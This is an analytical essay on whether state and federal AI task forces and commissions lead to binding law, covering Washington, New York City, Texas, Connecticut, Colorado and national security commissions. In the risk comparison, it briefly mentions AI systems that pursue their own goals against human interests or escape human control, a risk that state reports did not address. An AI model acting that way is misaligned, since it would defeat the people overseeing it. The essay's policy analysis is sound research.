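| Adopt federal principles for trustworthy AI | 13–1–1 | No bill |
| Make developers publish information about training data | 14–1–2 | Bill stalled |
| Make developers and deployers of high-risk AI manage the risks and disclose how | 13–0–2 | Two bills stalled |
| Spend more on science and technology education | 14–0–1 | No bill |
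| Let only clinicians deny care on medical grounds, and audit insurers' AI | 15–0–1 | Enacted: AI cannot be the sole basis for a denial |
| Set up an advisory group on AI at work | 13–0–2 | Rejected as an amendment |
| Make police disclose their use of AI | 11–3–1 | Enacted in part, for license plate readers only |
| Create a grant program for AI innovation | 14–0–1 | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
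| Regulate companion chatbots | Approved April 2026 | Already enacted |
| Create a permanent advisory body on AI | 15 in favor | No bill |

Support within the task force did not predict success in the legislature. Nobody voted against the proposal on high-risk AI, which would have put a broad mandate on private companies, but neither bill reached a floor vote. The police disclosure proposal drew the most opposition of any the task force passed, but part of it became law.

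The Washington State Office of the Attorney General (2026) correctly reported that lawmakers had enacted four of the eleven recommendations in whole or in part, but this does not show that the task force caused all four laws. The members announced in December 2025 that they would study chatbots, but endorsed chatbot rules only after the legislature had passed them. A senator had introduced the bill on insurers before the task force voted on its recommendation in September 2025. The recommendation on child sexual abuse material is the clearest case of one that came first. The Senate passed a bill on the subject in 2025, and it became law in 2026.

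Yuki Ishizuka of the attorney general's office, who chaired the task force, thought narrow measures did better because the harm to consumers was clearer. Ishizuka said at a panel covered in GeekWire's *As Washington state's AI task force winds down* (2026) that broad bills on governance or transparency are harder to connect with harm to people. Technology companies also opposed the broad bills more strongly, because complying with different rules in each state is expensive.

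Members voted down three proposals at their last meeting. The available tallies come from Citizen Portal's *AI task force backs standing advisory body* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the recording that gives the wrong day of the week. Its description of the two proposals that passed matches the official account.

- A proposal for six months' notice to unions before important changes involving generative AI failed by 8 votes to 9, with one abstention. Opponents worried about the cost and the burden on operations.
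- A proposal on data centers, which could have led to protections for electricity customers, failed by 6 to 10.
- A proposal for stronger bargaining rights over AI for public employees failed by 3 to 12.

The data center debate shows how one study can be used as a reason not to act on another. The interim report had listed data centers among the subjects the task force would examine, but several members argued that the subject was outside the task force's scope and better left to the utilities regulator or to a working group that the governor had set up.

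Members also weakened one of the proposals they adopted by changing the planned permanent body from an oversight body to an advisory one. Mary Joyce, a public commenter, criticized the change as "watering down the power of that body." The legislature had not taken up the proposal by August. Meanwhile, Ishizuka leads a new technology policy team in the attorney general's office, so some of the task force's knowledge has stayed in government.

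### What the reports contain

Washington produced more specific proposals than many states. Migineishvili and colleagues, most of them researchers in human-computer interaction, analyzed reports from all 18 states that had published one to see which AI benefits and risks policymakers discussed, and whether those risks matched researchers' concerns.

The researchers looked for committees by running up to 64 Google searches for each state and checking the first ten results. They stopped once they found a relevant committee, so a state with two could appear only once. The study includes the Wisconsin governor's task force but not the legislative committee that preferred data privacy to AI regulation. For Washington, it includes only the first report, from December 2024, and so leaves out ten of the state's eleven recommendations.

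The reports ran from 5 to 100 pages. The researchers developed a set of codes from seven reports chosen at random, and one researcher then applied the codes to all 18. Fifteen reports gave responsible governance as a motive for the committee's work, eleven gave economic growth, and ten gave better government operations. A report could give several motives.

**Benefits and risks.** The researchers sorted the discussion into nine areas, including health, education and government services. In each area, they scored a report's treatment of benefits as 0 (no mention), 1 (passing mention) or 2 (substantial discussion), and scored risks the same way. With 18 reports, the highest possible total in an area was 36 for benefits and 36 for risks.

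Benefits scored higher than risks, at 30 to 21 in government services and 23 to 17 in health. No report mentioned any risk of AI in agriculture. The difference across all areas was far larger than chance would explain (p < 0.0001), and it held up in a second analysis that accounted for similarities within states and sectors.

The method may exaggerate the gap somewhat. The committees often discussed risks such as bias and misinformation without tying them to a sector, and sector scores would miss some of that discussion. A committee can also describe ten uses of AI in farming without having thought hard about any of them. Still, a legislator who looked up one sector in these reports would usually learn more about AI's potential benefits there than about its risks.

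To find risks that committees missed, Migineishvili and colleagues compared committee reports with research, using the AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 documents into 24 categories. They compared the share of reports that mentioned each risk with the share of repository documents that did, counting any explicit mention in a report, however brief.

| Risk | Documents in the repository | Committee reports |
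|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 48% | 0% |

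The committees discussed discrimination about as often as researchers did and were more likely to mention systems that work worse for some groups than others. They rarely discussed the most extreme risks, which matter most for frontier AI. No report mentioned AI systems that pursue their own goals against human interests.

The paper's figure for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm is 16% in its table but 13% in its text. The table is probably right, because three of the 18 reports would be 16.7%, and no whole number of reports comes to 13%.

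The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Documents were included in the repository because they classify AI risks, whereas many committees had other work to do. Oregon's report on definitions, for example, would not be expected to discuss an AI system that escapes human control. But some committees had a broad assignment, and a single sentence about a risk was enough to count as mentioning it. Correcting a few misread reports could not close a gap of 48 percentage points.

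Washington's later work suggests that the omission was not limited to early reports. The December 2025 interim report mentions loss of control in its summary of a US Senate bill that would require tests for it, but none of the task force's eleven recommendations deals with loss of control.

Most committees heard mainly from industry, then from government and academia. Of the 35 outside participants named in New Jersey's report, 19 came from companies, including Microsoft and startups. Eleven came from universities and three from civic groups, although the report called for attention to underserved communities.

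Washington's membership was more varied, but industry's share was similar. Excluding legislators, state officials and the police chief, five of the remaining ten members worked for companies or trade associations, close to New Jersey's 54%. Washington's members could vote, however, while New Jersey's participants only contributed to the report. Industry's presence doesn't prove that it shaped the conclusions, but it does make it less surprising that the committees treated the spread of AI as inevitable and seldom considered slowing it down.

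Many of the recommendations called for more deliberation, data or committees. Vermont's task force, which reported in 2020, advised against new state regulation of AI "at this time" but urged immediate investment in the technology. Connecticut's working group proposed a permanent advisory committee. Georgia's urged the legislature to keep monitoring and updating state law, without specifying which laws to update. Arkansas recommended legal protections against "misuse of AI," which leaves nearly all the details of a law to be worked out.

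Migineishvili and colleagues blame this partly on missing definitions. Some committees never defined AI, and others left terms like "high-risk" unexplained. The researchers do not say how many recommendations were only for further study. Some reports went beyond calls for study. Texas's council proposed mandatory risk assessments for high-risk AI in both government and business, and Illinois's task force recommended assessments throughout a system's life. In Washington, two of the eleven recommendations were for another advisory body, while several others would have put duties on companies.

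### New York City's task force and the systems it could not see

A task force can also fail for lack of information. The best-known example is New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force, one of the first bodies of its kind in the United States. It was set up to study software that city agencies use to make or help make decisions, such as programs that assign children to schools or direct police patrols.

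New York City's task force started as a much stronger bill. In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of the City Council, proposed that agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used for policing, imposing penalties or targeting services. The bill would also have let members of the public enter their own data and see the results. City officials and technology companies raised concerns about security and trade secrets, and the council replaced these duties with a task force. The revised bill became Local Law 49 in January 2018.

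The new law required the task force to recommend which systems the city should cover, how a person could get an explanation of a decision, how to find out whether a system harmed some groups disproportionately, and what the city should tell the public. That May, Mayor Bill de Blasio named the members, who included city officials, academics and advocates.

But the law did not entitle the members to see the systems, and it did not require agencies to give the task force a list of the systems they used. It also did not require any disclosure that would reveal proprietary information, interfere with law enforcement or compromise public safety, so companies that sold software to the city could treat how it worked as a trade secret, and the police could cite the law enforcement exception.

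The members spent much of their time on what counted as an automated decision system. A broad definition could include ordinary spreadsheets, and a narrow one could leave out software that affected people's lives. Without real examples to test, they had little basis for choosing a definition. In April 2019 two academic members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the City Council that the city had not given the task force the information it needed about specific systems. City officials had a partial defense, because the law called for general procedures, not an audit of particular programs. But it is hard to write a good procedure for explaining decisions without knowing how agencies make them.

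The task force published its report in November 2019. The report recommended that the city create a central structure to manage these systems, build expertise in its agencies and involve the public more. It contained no inventory and did not evaluate any system in detail. On the same day, the mayor signed an executive order creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer.

Within weeks, critics outside the task force published *Confronting Black Boxes*, a "shadow report" edited by Rashida Richardson for the AI Now Institute, a research center then at New York University. It described how the process had broken down and made more detailed recommendations. Several contributors wanted future task forces to have a legal right to information before they started work.

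The failed Texas bill would have solved part of this problem by making agencies submit their inventories before the council wrote its report. In New York, a local law requiring city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use came only in 2022, more than two years after the task force had finished.

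## Whether commissions' recommendations become binding law

New York City's 2022 law on algorithmic tools followed its task force's report, but that does not show that the report led to the law. The same doubt applies to every task force, because its members and a legislature that later enacts something similar may both have been responding to the same events or lobbyists. Task forces may still matter through agenda-setting, which means bringing a problem or a proposed solution to the point where lawmakers decide on it.

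### How an idea reaches a vote

The best-known account of agenda-setting is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon, an American political scientist, wanted to know why lawmakers take up some ideas and ignore others that seem just as good. In the late 1970s, he conducted 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transportation.

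He described three "streams" that run through government at the same time. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition they had tolerated as something the government should fix, perhaps because a statistic changes or a disaster happens. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often years before anyone asks for them. The solutions that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them. The political stream consists of elections, changes in the public mood and pressure from organized groups.

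A proposal has a good chance of becoming law when the three streams meet, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Some windows open without warning, as after a plane crash, and others open on a schedule, as when a program needs renewal or a budget falls due. Windows tend to close quickly, so a solution that isn't ready usually misses its chance. Much depends on policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people who use their time and reputation to attach a solution they already favor to a problem that has just become urgent.

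An AI task force works mostly in what Kingdon called the policy stream, where specialists develop proposals. Its members can define terms, collect proposals and learn which ones companies and advocates would accept, but they cannot create public alarm or change which party holds a majority. Kingdon found that academics and other specialists had more influence over which solutions lawmakers considered than over which subjects lawmakers took up. If that holds for AI, a task force should affect the wording of a law more than whether the legislature passes one.

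Kingdon's account explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, since analysts usually recognize a policy window after a law has passed. The streams are also less separate than the metaphor suggests, because a legislature that creates a task force deliberately brings politicians and specialists together.

### Fifty-one national security commissions

Commissions have a poor reputation in Washington. Lloyd Cutler, a White House lawyer under two presidents, used to joke that a departing president leaves his successor three envelopes to open in successive crises. The first says to blame your predecessor, the second to appoint a commission, and the third to prepare three envelopes.

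The political scientist Jordan Tama argued in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) that many commissions deserve more credit than they get. He defined a commission as a temporary advisory panel, created by Congress or the executive branch, that includes at least one private citizen and must report within four years. Washington's AI task force would fit this definition except that it is a state body. Alaska's proposed task force would not fit because its members would all be legislators.

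Tama argues that commissions get their influence more from political credibility than from expertise. Congress and the president often agree that something must change but cannot agree on what. A proposal from a respected, independent panel with members from both parties can then serve as a focal point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to. Politicians also take less risk when they back a plan that the other party's elder statesmen have endorsed.

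A commission's recommendations are most likely to become law when the panel is unanimous. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), Tama reports that more than two-thirds of the commissions he studied issued unanimous final reports. Members often had no further political ambitions and spent dozens of hours together in private. They also knew that a dissent would weaken the report. Slade Gorton, a former Republican senator who served on the 9/11 Commission, said that he and others chose not to write minority opinions.

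Tama opens with a commission that President George W. Bush appointed in February 2004 to reduce election-year political pressure after inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. In March 2005 the commission unanimously made 74 proposals, including a national security service within the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and a national security division at the Justice Department. The FBI's director opposed the first, and Justice Department officials were divided over the second. Bush endorsed both, and a White House adviser met frequently with agency heads to press them to act on the proposals they resisted. Both reorganizations happened within a year, and officials from the Justice Department and the FBI told Tama that the commission's report was the reason.

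In *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), the book's statistical chapter, Tama analyzed all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. To measure their influence, he checked whether the government adopted each commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, including commissioners, staff and government officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large).

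Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) give the main scores in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a set of reviews of the book with a reply from Tama. The median commission scored 2.95, almost the middle of the scale. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on assigning women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

Three conditions went with greater influence:

- **A crisis.** Tama defined a crisis as a disaster or a government scandal, because political pressure is hard to measure directly. Commissions created in response to one did better than those created in quiet times to promote a policy.
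- **Executive appointment.** Presidents and agencies appoint members faster than Congress does, and the members tend to disagree less along party lines. Congress nevertheless created 29 of the 45 national security panels formed between 1993 and 2011.
- **A narrow mandate.** A panel with one subject can agree more easily and campaign for a few proposals.

Tama points out that politicians often appoint a commission after a disaster to take the pressure off themselves, yet these commissions lead to more reform than the ones they create because they want to change policy. The motive behind a commission is therefore a poor guide to its effects, which weakens an argument that critics often make about AI task forces.

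These conditions are only tendencies. The 9/11 Commission had the highest score even though Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. Its members agreed with one another and kept lobbying for their proposals after the commission had officially disbanded.

Most state AI task forces meet few of the three conditions. No single disaster prompted them, many have very broad assignments, and legislatures created many of them. They also have trouble reaching unanimity. In Washington, each of the eight recommendations adopted in 2025 drew at least one no vote or abstention. The task force's members held seats for particular interests, such as labor and industry, and had reason to defend those interests. Tama saw a similar weakness in the 2010 commission on the federal debt, where 12 of the 18 members were sitting members of Congress and only 11 approved the final proposals.

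### How far the findings hold

The interview scores rest on few opinions. Between two and twenty people rated each commission, with a median of six, and some had served on the commission they were rating. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers in Holsti and colleagues, compared a 1996 commission on intelligence (2.78) with a 2000 commission on terrorism (3.08). The terrorism commission scored higher, although the government had adopted none of its main recommendations a year and a half later. Johnson thought the intelligence commission had brought about many quiet changes inside the agencies, but he was not neutral, because he had worked for its chairman. Tama replied that the officials he interviewed would have known about quiet changes and taken them into account. He later extended the data to January 2009 and released them as *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013), so other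 researchers can check the analysis.

Tama's standard for success is also fairly easy to meet, because a commission succeeds if the government adopts its proposals, even if agencies then carry them out badly or not at all. Erik Dahl, another reviewer, noted that this partly explains why Tama's conclusions differ from those of Amy Zegart (2007), who tracked every unclassified recommendation for intelligence reform from 1991 to 2001. Of the 340 recommendations, 268 (79%) led to no action, and agencies fully implemented 35. Zegart counted recommendations from think tanks and internal government studies as well as commissions, and nearly all of them came in years without a major crisis.

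Her count also stops just before the terrorist attacks of September 2001, after which some neglected proposals became law. In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman recommended a homeland security agency, and the press and the new administration largely ignored it. After the attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman invited the two men to testify and introduced a bill based on their proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. Much as Kingdon would expect, a report can go unused until events create an opportunity to act on it.

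The statistics cover every commission in the period, not only the successful ones. But all 51 dealt with national security, and Tama's eight main case studies all concern commissions on terrorism. He expects the same pattern in domestic policy, although he acknowledges that changes to national security agencies rarely affect most Americans' living standards and therefore meet less resistance. Rules for private AI developers impose costs on companies that can hire lobbyists, so they would probably meet more resistance than reorganizing an agency.

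An older study covered a wider range of subjects. According to Tama, Thomas Wolanin traced the government's response to 99 commissions and found in 1975 that the government had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. This measure also does not show that the commissions caused the government to act.

A crisis can lead a government both to appoint a commission and to pass a reform, so reforms that follow crisis commissions might have passed anyway. Congress passed three major counterterrorism laws after the 2001 attacks. Tama credits commissions with prompting two of them, but the third, the Patriot Act, passed within weeks without one. To estimate the effect of commissions, a researcher would need to compare similar crises with and without them, and all 51 of Tama's cases include a commission.

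Tama's best evidence of what would have happened without the commission comes from officials who opposed a reform and said it went through only because of the report. Their testimony is useful because they had no motive to flatter the commission, but it exists for only some cases.

Tama concedes that most commission proposals are not new. The idea of a single director of national intelligence dates back at least to 1971, and Lee Hamilton publicly endorsed it before becoming the 9/11 Commission's vice chair. Congress created the post in 2004. Tama thinks the commission made it possible to pass this old idea by giving it bipartisan credibility. His later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, adds that presidents can use commissions to gain power over agencies, because the reforms often centralize decisions.

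Governments sometimes create commissions to preempt initiatives they don't want, which is one of the reasons from earlier scholarship that Tama lists in *A Theory of Commission Influence* (2011). Such a commission might still help a different reform later, depending on who takes up its report.

### The federal AI commission and the defense bills

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Congress passes one of these acts every year to set military policy. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and other members came from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

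By Tama's criteria, the commission should have had little influence, because no disaster had prompted it, Congress had created it, and its mandate covered almost every way AI might affect national security. But its members sent Congress batches of recommendations during 2020, before the final report, with draft legal text that committee staff could put into the next defense bill.

The act for fiscal year 2021 became law on January 1, 2021, two months before the final report. It placed the Pentagon's AI center under the deputy secretary of defense and authorized a steering committee on emerging technology. It also responded to a commission recommendation by creating another advisory body, a task force to plan shared computing and data for academic AI researchers. The commission had proposed similar measures the year before.

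In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners asked for far more. They wanted the Defense Department to be ready for AI by 2025, a new academy to train civil servants in digital skills, a White House council on technology competition, and an increase in civilian AI research funding to $32 billion a year by 2026. By the end of 2025 Congress had not founded the academy or approved research money on that scale. The defense act for fiscal year 2023 did include the Advancing American AI Act, which requires agencies to list their uses of AI. It also directs the White House budget office to consider the commission's recommended practices when it writes guidance for agencies. Because the statute names the commission, there is little doubt that the commission's work affected the text.

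The commission's role in other provisions is less certain. Senators Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman had introduced a bill for a national AI strategy in May 2019, before the commission published its interim report. The House science committee wrote the National AI Initiative Act, which became part of the same 2021 law. Stanford University had campaigned for a national computing resource for researchers. Many members of Congress were already worried about competition with China, which was why they had created the commission. The annual defense bill was going to pass anyway, and its regular schedule made it what Kingdon would call a predictable policy window. The commission's most distinctive contribution was probably having text ready in time for it.

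These provisions mostly gave orders to agencies or funded research. None placed a safety duty on private AI developers, and the commission had not focused on such duties. Its recommendations that came closest to a private-sector mandate were for export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Commerce Department imposed sweeping controls in October 2022 under powers it already had. Commissioner Jason Matheny had joined the White House staff in 2021 and could have brought the commission's ideas with him. But officials had other reasons to act and had already restricted some sales to Chinese companies.

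### Texas

Texas followed the expected order of a study and then a law. In 2023 the legislature created the Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to study how state agencies used AI. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, wrote the bill and later helped lead the council. In 2024 he chaired a House select committee on AI.

The Texas proposal for mandatory risk assessments comes from the 2024 *Final Interim Report*, which also recommended that the state "implement transparency standards for high-risk AI in the private sector." Migineishvili and colleagues list the report as the council's work, but the select committee may have written it. Texas House committees normally call the reports they write between sessions interim reports, and private companies' use of AI was outside the council's main assignment.

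In December 2024, Capriglione filed a bill that closely matched the report. It would have imposed duties on private developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk AI, including a duty to assess its effects. In March 2025 he replaced it with a much narrower bill, House Bill 149, which the governor signed that June. The final act does not require companies to assess high-risk systems.

The recommendations reached the legislature as a bill within weeks, but the bill later lost most of its requirements for private companies. Business groups and conservative policy organizations had attacked the first version as too burdensome, and a new president who opposed strict AI regulation took office in January 2025. The study gave lawmakers a specific proposal, but political conditions determined how much of it survived.

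Capriglione might have filed the December bill even without a Texas report. He created the council, led a study and sponsored both versions of the act. He also took part in a working group, convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, in which legislators from many states discussed similar bills. In Kingdon's terms he was a policy entrepreneur, and he may have used the study to advance the legislation.

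### Connecticut

Connecticut's 2023 law both imposed binding rules on state agencies and created a working group, so the rules on inventories and assessments did not come from the group's recommendations. Senator James Maroney, a Democrat who helped lead the working group, also helped lead the multistate group of legislators.

The working group held seven meetings and heard more than 20 speakers. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, its 2024 report focused on how to promote transparency and accountability. Besides the permanent advisory committee, the group proposed an online "citizens AI academy."

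Maroney followed the working group with a bill that would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to guard against discrimination. The Senate passed the bill in spring 2024, but the House never voted on it because Governor Ned Lamont, whose signature it needed, was opposed. Lamont, also a Democrat, feared that strict rules would drive companies away, and the working group's credibility did not win him over. A narrower version passed the Senate in 2025, but his opposition again kept it from a House vote.

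Brennen reports that in 2026 Connecticut enacted protections for whistleblowers who work for developers of frontier models, as California and New York did in laws passed in 2025. Connecticut did not adopt those states' requirements for risk assessments and incident reports. It did limit dynamic pricing, the use of software to change prices from moment to moment. Both provisions bind private companies, but they are much narrower than the duties in Maroney's first bill. Legislators probably drew the whistleblower provision more from other states' laws than from the working group's report of two years earlier.

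The working group may have had more effect in Colorado, whose 2024 act closely resembled Maroney's bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, belonged to the same multistate group as Maroney. If Connecticut's study helped shape Maroney's bill, its ideas became binding law in Colorado while they were failing in Connecticut.

### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI act and then studied it. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with a letter expressing reservations and asking legislators to improve it before its February 2026 effective date. The main purpose of a separate law, House Bill 24-1468, was to create the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force to consider changes, although CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026) describes the bill as a framework for AI and biometric technology.

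The task force reported on February 1, 2025, sorting the disputed parts of the act by how likely its members were to agree on changes. They agreed on relatively few changes, thought some others needed more time, and firmly disagreed on the rest. One request was for a more specific definition of the "consequential decisions" the act covered, such as decisions about jobs or loans.

A bill to revise the act failed that spring. In an August 2025 special session, legislators passed Senate Bill 25B-004, which moved the act's start date to June 30, 2026. CAID describes this bill in one place as a new transparency law with impact assessments and in another as the delay, but the enacted version only changed the date.

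In October 2025 Polis convened a second body, the AI Policy Work Group, with members from consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, technology companies and investors. On March 17, 2026 it unanimously proposed to repeal the act and replace it with a narrower one:

| Subject | 2024 act | Work group's draft, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When a system is covered | AI is a "substantial factor" in a decision | The technology "materially influences" the outcome |
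| Main duties | Assess risks, prevent discrimination and make disclosures | Tell consumers before use, and explain an adverse decision within 30 days |
| Consumers' remedies | Correction and appeal | Correction and human review |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |

Only the attorney general could enforce the draft, after giving a company 90 days to fix a violation. Companies would also have to keep compliance records for three years. By July, legislators had significantly narrowed the 2024 act, according to Brennen.

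The two Colorado bodies dealt with the same statute about a year apart, and the contrast between them fits Tama's findings. The legislature's task force published its disagreements, and the revision failed. The governor's group had a narrower job and agreed unanimously, and a revision passed within months.

But other conditions had changed too. By spring 2026 the start date was only weeks away, which put pressure on everyone to settle. The president's executive order of December 2025 had singled out Colorado's act for criticism and threatened states that kept "onerous" AI laws. Brennen reports a near-total collapse of broad rules against algorithmic discrimination nationwide in 2026, which suggests that Colorado's act would have been in trouble even if neither body had existed. And Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the act, so the work group may have given credibility to a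 decision he had already made.

Colorado also shows that advice can lead legislators to scale back binding law. Someone who counted only new mandates after a report would miss this effect. They would also wrongly credit the task force with an act that legislators had passed before its first meeting.

### What a fair test needs

To tell whether studying AI leads to mandates, researchers would have to look beyond the apparent successes. They would also need to examine states that studied AI and passed no mandate, and states that passed a mandate without a study. One published claim seems to offer such a comparison. Migineishvili and colleagues write that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws, citing a study of voting on AI bills by Parinandi and colleagues.

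That study does not support the claim. Parinandi and colleagues recorded whether each legislator sat on the standing legislative committee that handled the bill. Members of those committees were somewhat more likely to vote yes on consumer-protection bills. The finding concerns individual votes, not whether a state passed a law, and it does not cover task forces. It may only mean that legislators tend to support bills their own committee has amended and approved. The misreading is easy to make because Migineishvili and colleagues call task forces "AI committees." The error appears in their background discussion and does not affect their analysis of the 18 reports.

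The other part of the voting study, on when states adopted AI laws, doesn't show whether commissions' recommendations become binding law either. It counts any enacted AI bill as adoption, including bills in Alabama and Illinois that created study bodies. One of its two models drops a state from the data after its first AI law, so if that law created a task force, the model would exclude any binding law that followed.

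No published list gives every private-sector mandate in every state with its date, so this count covers only laws that require frontier AI developers to publish or follow safety frameworks. California and New York passed such laws in 2025, and Illinois did in 2026. The four-way table compares these three states with the 18 that had published a committee report, according to the list by Migineishvili and colleagues.

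| | Frontier safety mandate | No frontier safety mandate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published committee report | 2 (California, Illinois) | 16 | 18 |
| No published report on the list | 1 (New York) | 31 | 32 |

Of the 18 states with a report, 11% passed a mandate, against 3% of states without one. But three laws are too few to show a difference. If the three laws were distributed among states at random, at least two would be in states with reports about 29% of the time. Counting Connecticut's whistleblower protections as a fourth mandate would lower that figure to about 13%, so the result depends heavily on how one classifies a single clause.

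The two apparent successes are also weak evidence of influence. The California report on the list, published in 2023, dealt with generative AI in state government, although a separate working group there reported on frontier models in 2025. Illinois's task force did recommend regular risk assessments in December 2024, but legislators had already shown they were willing to regulate private companies. They regulated employers' use of AI in job interviews in 2019 and passed a broader law on discrimination by AI in employment earlier in 2024.

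New York, the clearest counterexample, passed a frontier AI mandate although the list includes no report from the state. The search could have missed one, and New York City's task force does not count because it was a city body. Utah, which is also not among the 18 states, passed a law in 2024 that requires some private businesses to disclose their use of AI.

Some of the 16 states in the opposite position were never trying to pass a mandate. Vermont's task force advised against new regulation, Oregon's had to study definitions, and Wisconsin's listed report was about the workforce. These task forces did not recommend rules, so it would be unfair to call them failures because none followed. It would be better to compare each recommendation with what the legislature later did, as Brewer's list does for Washington.

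The dates of reports and mandates matter as much as their totals. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, dates several of the state reports, including Indiana's to October 10, 2024 and Kentucky's to November 13, 2024. A researcher could use such dates in a model that follows each state year by year and estimates whether a private-sector mandate is more likely after a report. Colorado's 2024 act would then correctly count as a mandate passed without a prior report.

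The model would also need to account for why some states create task forces. A legislature already interested in AI is more likely both to order a study and to pass rules. Parinandi and colleagues found weak evidence that states adopted AI laws more readily if they had larger economies, unified Democratic control or more earlier AI bills. Each of these traits could produce a correlation between reports and mandates even if the reports had no effect.

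Comparing states also assumes that one state's study does not affect another's laws, which is doubtful because Connecticut's bill and Colorado's act are similar. Parinandi and colleagues found no sign that states followed neighbors or ideologically similar states in adopting AI laws. But their data end in 2022, before the multistate working group spread its model bills and before most of the private mandates existed.

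Tama's claim about executive appointment would be hard to test on the state bodies, because it isn't always clear who is in charge of them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* classifies Washington's task force as executive, although the legislature created it. There is also no equivalent yet of Tama's crisis commissions, and in this respect the state reports of 2023 to 2025 resemble the intelligence studies of the 1990s. A count that stops in 2026 could miss later uses of the reports, as Zegart's count missed the Department of Homeland Security.

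## Whether non-binding laws build the state's ability to govern AI

A study or a small office can be worth having even if no mandate follows, because it may leave the government better prepared to act later. Political scientists use the term state capacity for the staff, expertise, information, money and legal authority a government can use to carry out policy. Defenders of non-binding AI laws often argue that the laws are worthwhile because they build this capacity. A state that has hired a few specialists and listed the AI systems its agencies use should be able to write better rules, and enforce them sooner, than a state that has done neither.

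The argument is plausible but vague. It is easier to check one part at a time.

### Five parts of state capacity

| Part | Clause that could supply it | Evidence that it did |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and expertise | Creates posts or an office, or speeds up hiring | Skilled people hold the posts and have time for the work |
| Information | Orders an AI inventory, or gives a body the right to demand documents | The list includes the systems outsiders already know about |
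| Money | Appropriates funds or allows fees | The money appears in later budgets as well as the first |
| Legal authority | Lets a body make rules, inspect a system, stop it or waive a rule | The body has used the power |
| Permanence | Sets no end date, or renews the body | The work continues after its sponsors leave office |

Hooshidary and colleagues reported that Washington State's AI inventory for 2023 identified 129 automated decision systems among 8,379 applications. Such an inventory helps a state supervise its own agencies, but it contains little about how private companies build or use AI.

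Legal authority can take forms other than the power to fine. New York City's task force, for example, would have gained a lot from a right to see the systems it was studying. Funding is the part that study mandates most often leave out, and some laws allow for this. Texas excused agencies from duties that the legislature has not funded.

Of the five parts, permanence is the easiest to add later. West Virginia's legislature extended its task force to July 2027. A 2025 Illinois bill would have written the state's task force into the permanent code and required it to report periodically, according to Government Technology's *States Weigh Legislation to Establish, Preserve AI Oversight*. But a body can last for years without gaining any of the other four.

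### How federal agencies carried out their AI duties

The most careful measurement of whether laws of this type build capacity covers the federal government. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examines three measures that give orders to federal agencies but place no duty on companies: President Trump's 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, his December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020.

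The Stanford researchers went through each text line by line and found 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that an agency had carried out each one. Where a requirement was vague, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

| Measure | Requirements | Carried out | Not carried out | Could not confirm either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
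| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 7 (16%) | 26 (58%) |

These counts are the whole numbers that fit the percentages in the paper. The paper's text says 11 were carried out, but only 12 matches the 27% and brings the total to 45. Its summary table also swaps the headings "implemented" and "not implemented".

The statute did worst, with all four of its requirements that had deadlines going unmet. Two of them concerned staff. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring, was supposed to plan and then create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed. The other two required the White House budget office to give agencies guidance on buying and using AI, and the agencies to publish plans for following it. The agencies therefore failed to take the steps that would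 have given them more capacity. This is a general weakness of building capacity by statute, because an agency needs some spare staff and attention before it can obey an order to get more.

Lawrence and colleagues then examined two duties that bear directly on legal authority and information. The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans listing the statutes that let them regulate AI, the AI-related information they collected from companies and any rules they intended to make. The order did not name the agencies it covered, so the researchers identified 41 that it probably covered. Five had published a plan. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes and four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the safety of cars and aircraft, had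 not published one.

The 2020 order also required most agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses, and federal guidance set a deadline of March 2022. Of 220 agencies that the order might have covered, 168 (76%) had no published inventory that November. Some of them may not have used AI, so the researchers also checked 49 agencies that an earlier survey had found using it. Of those, 23 (47%) had not published an inventory.

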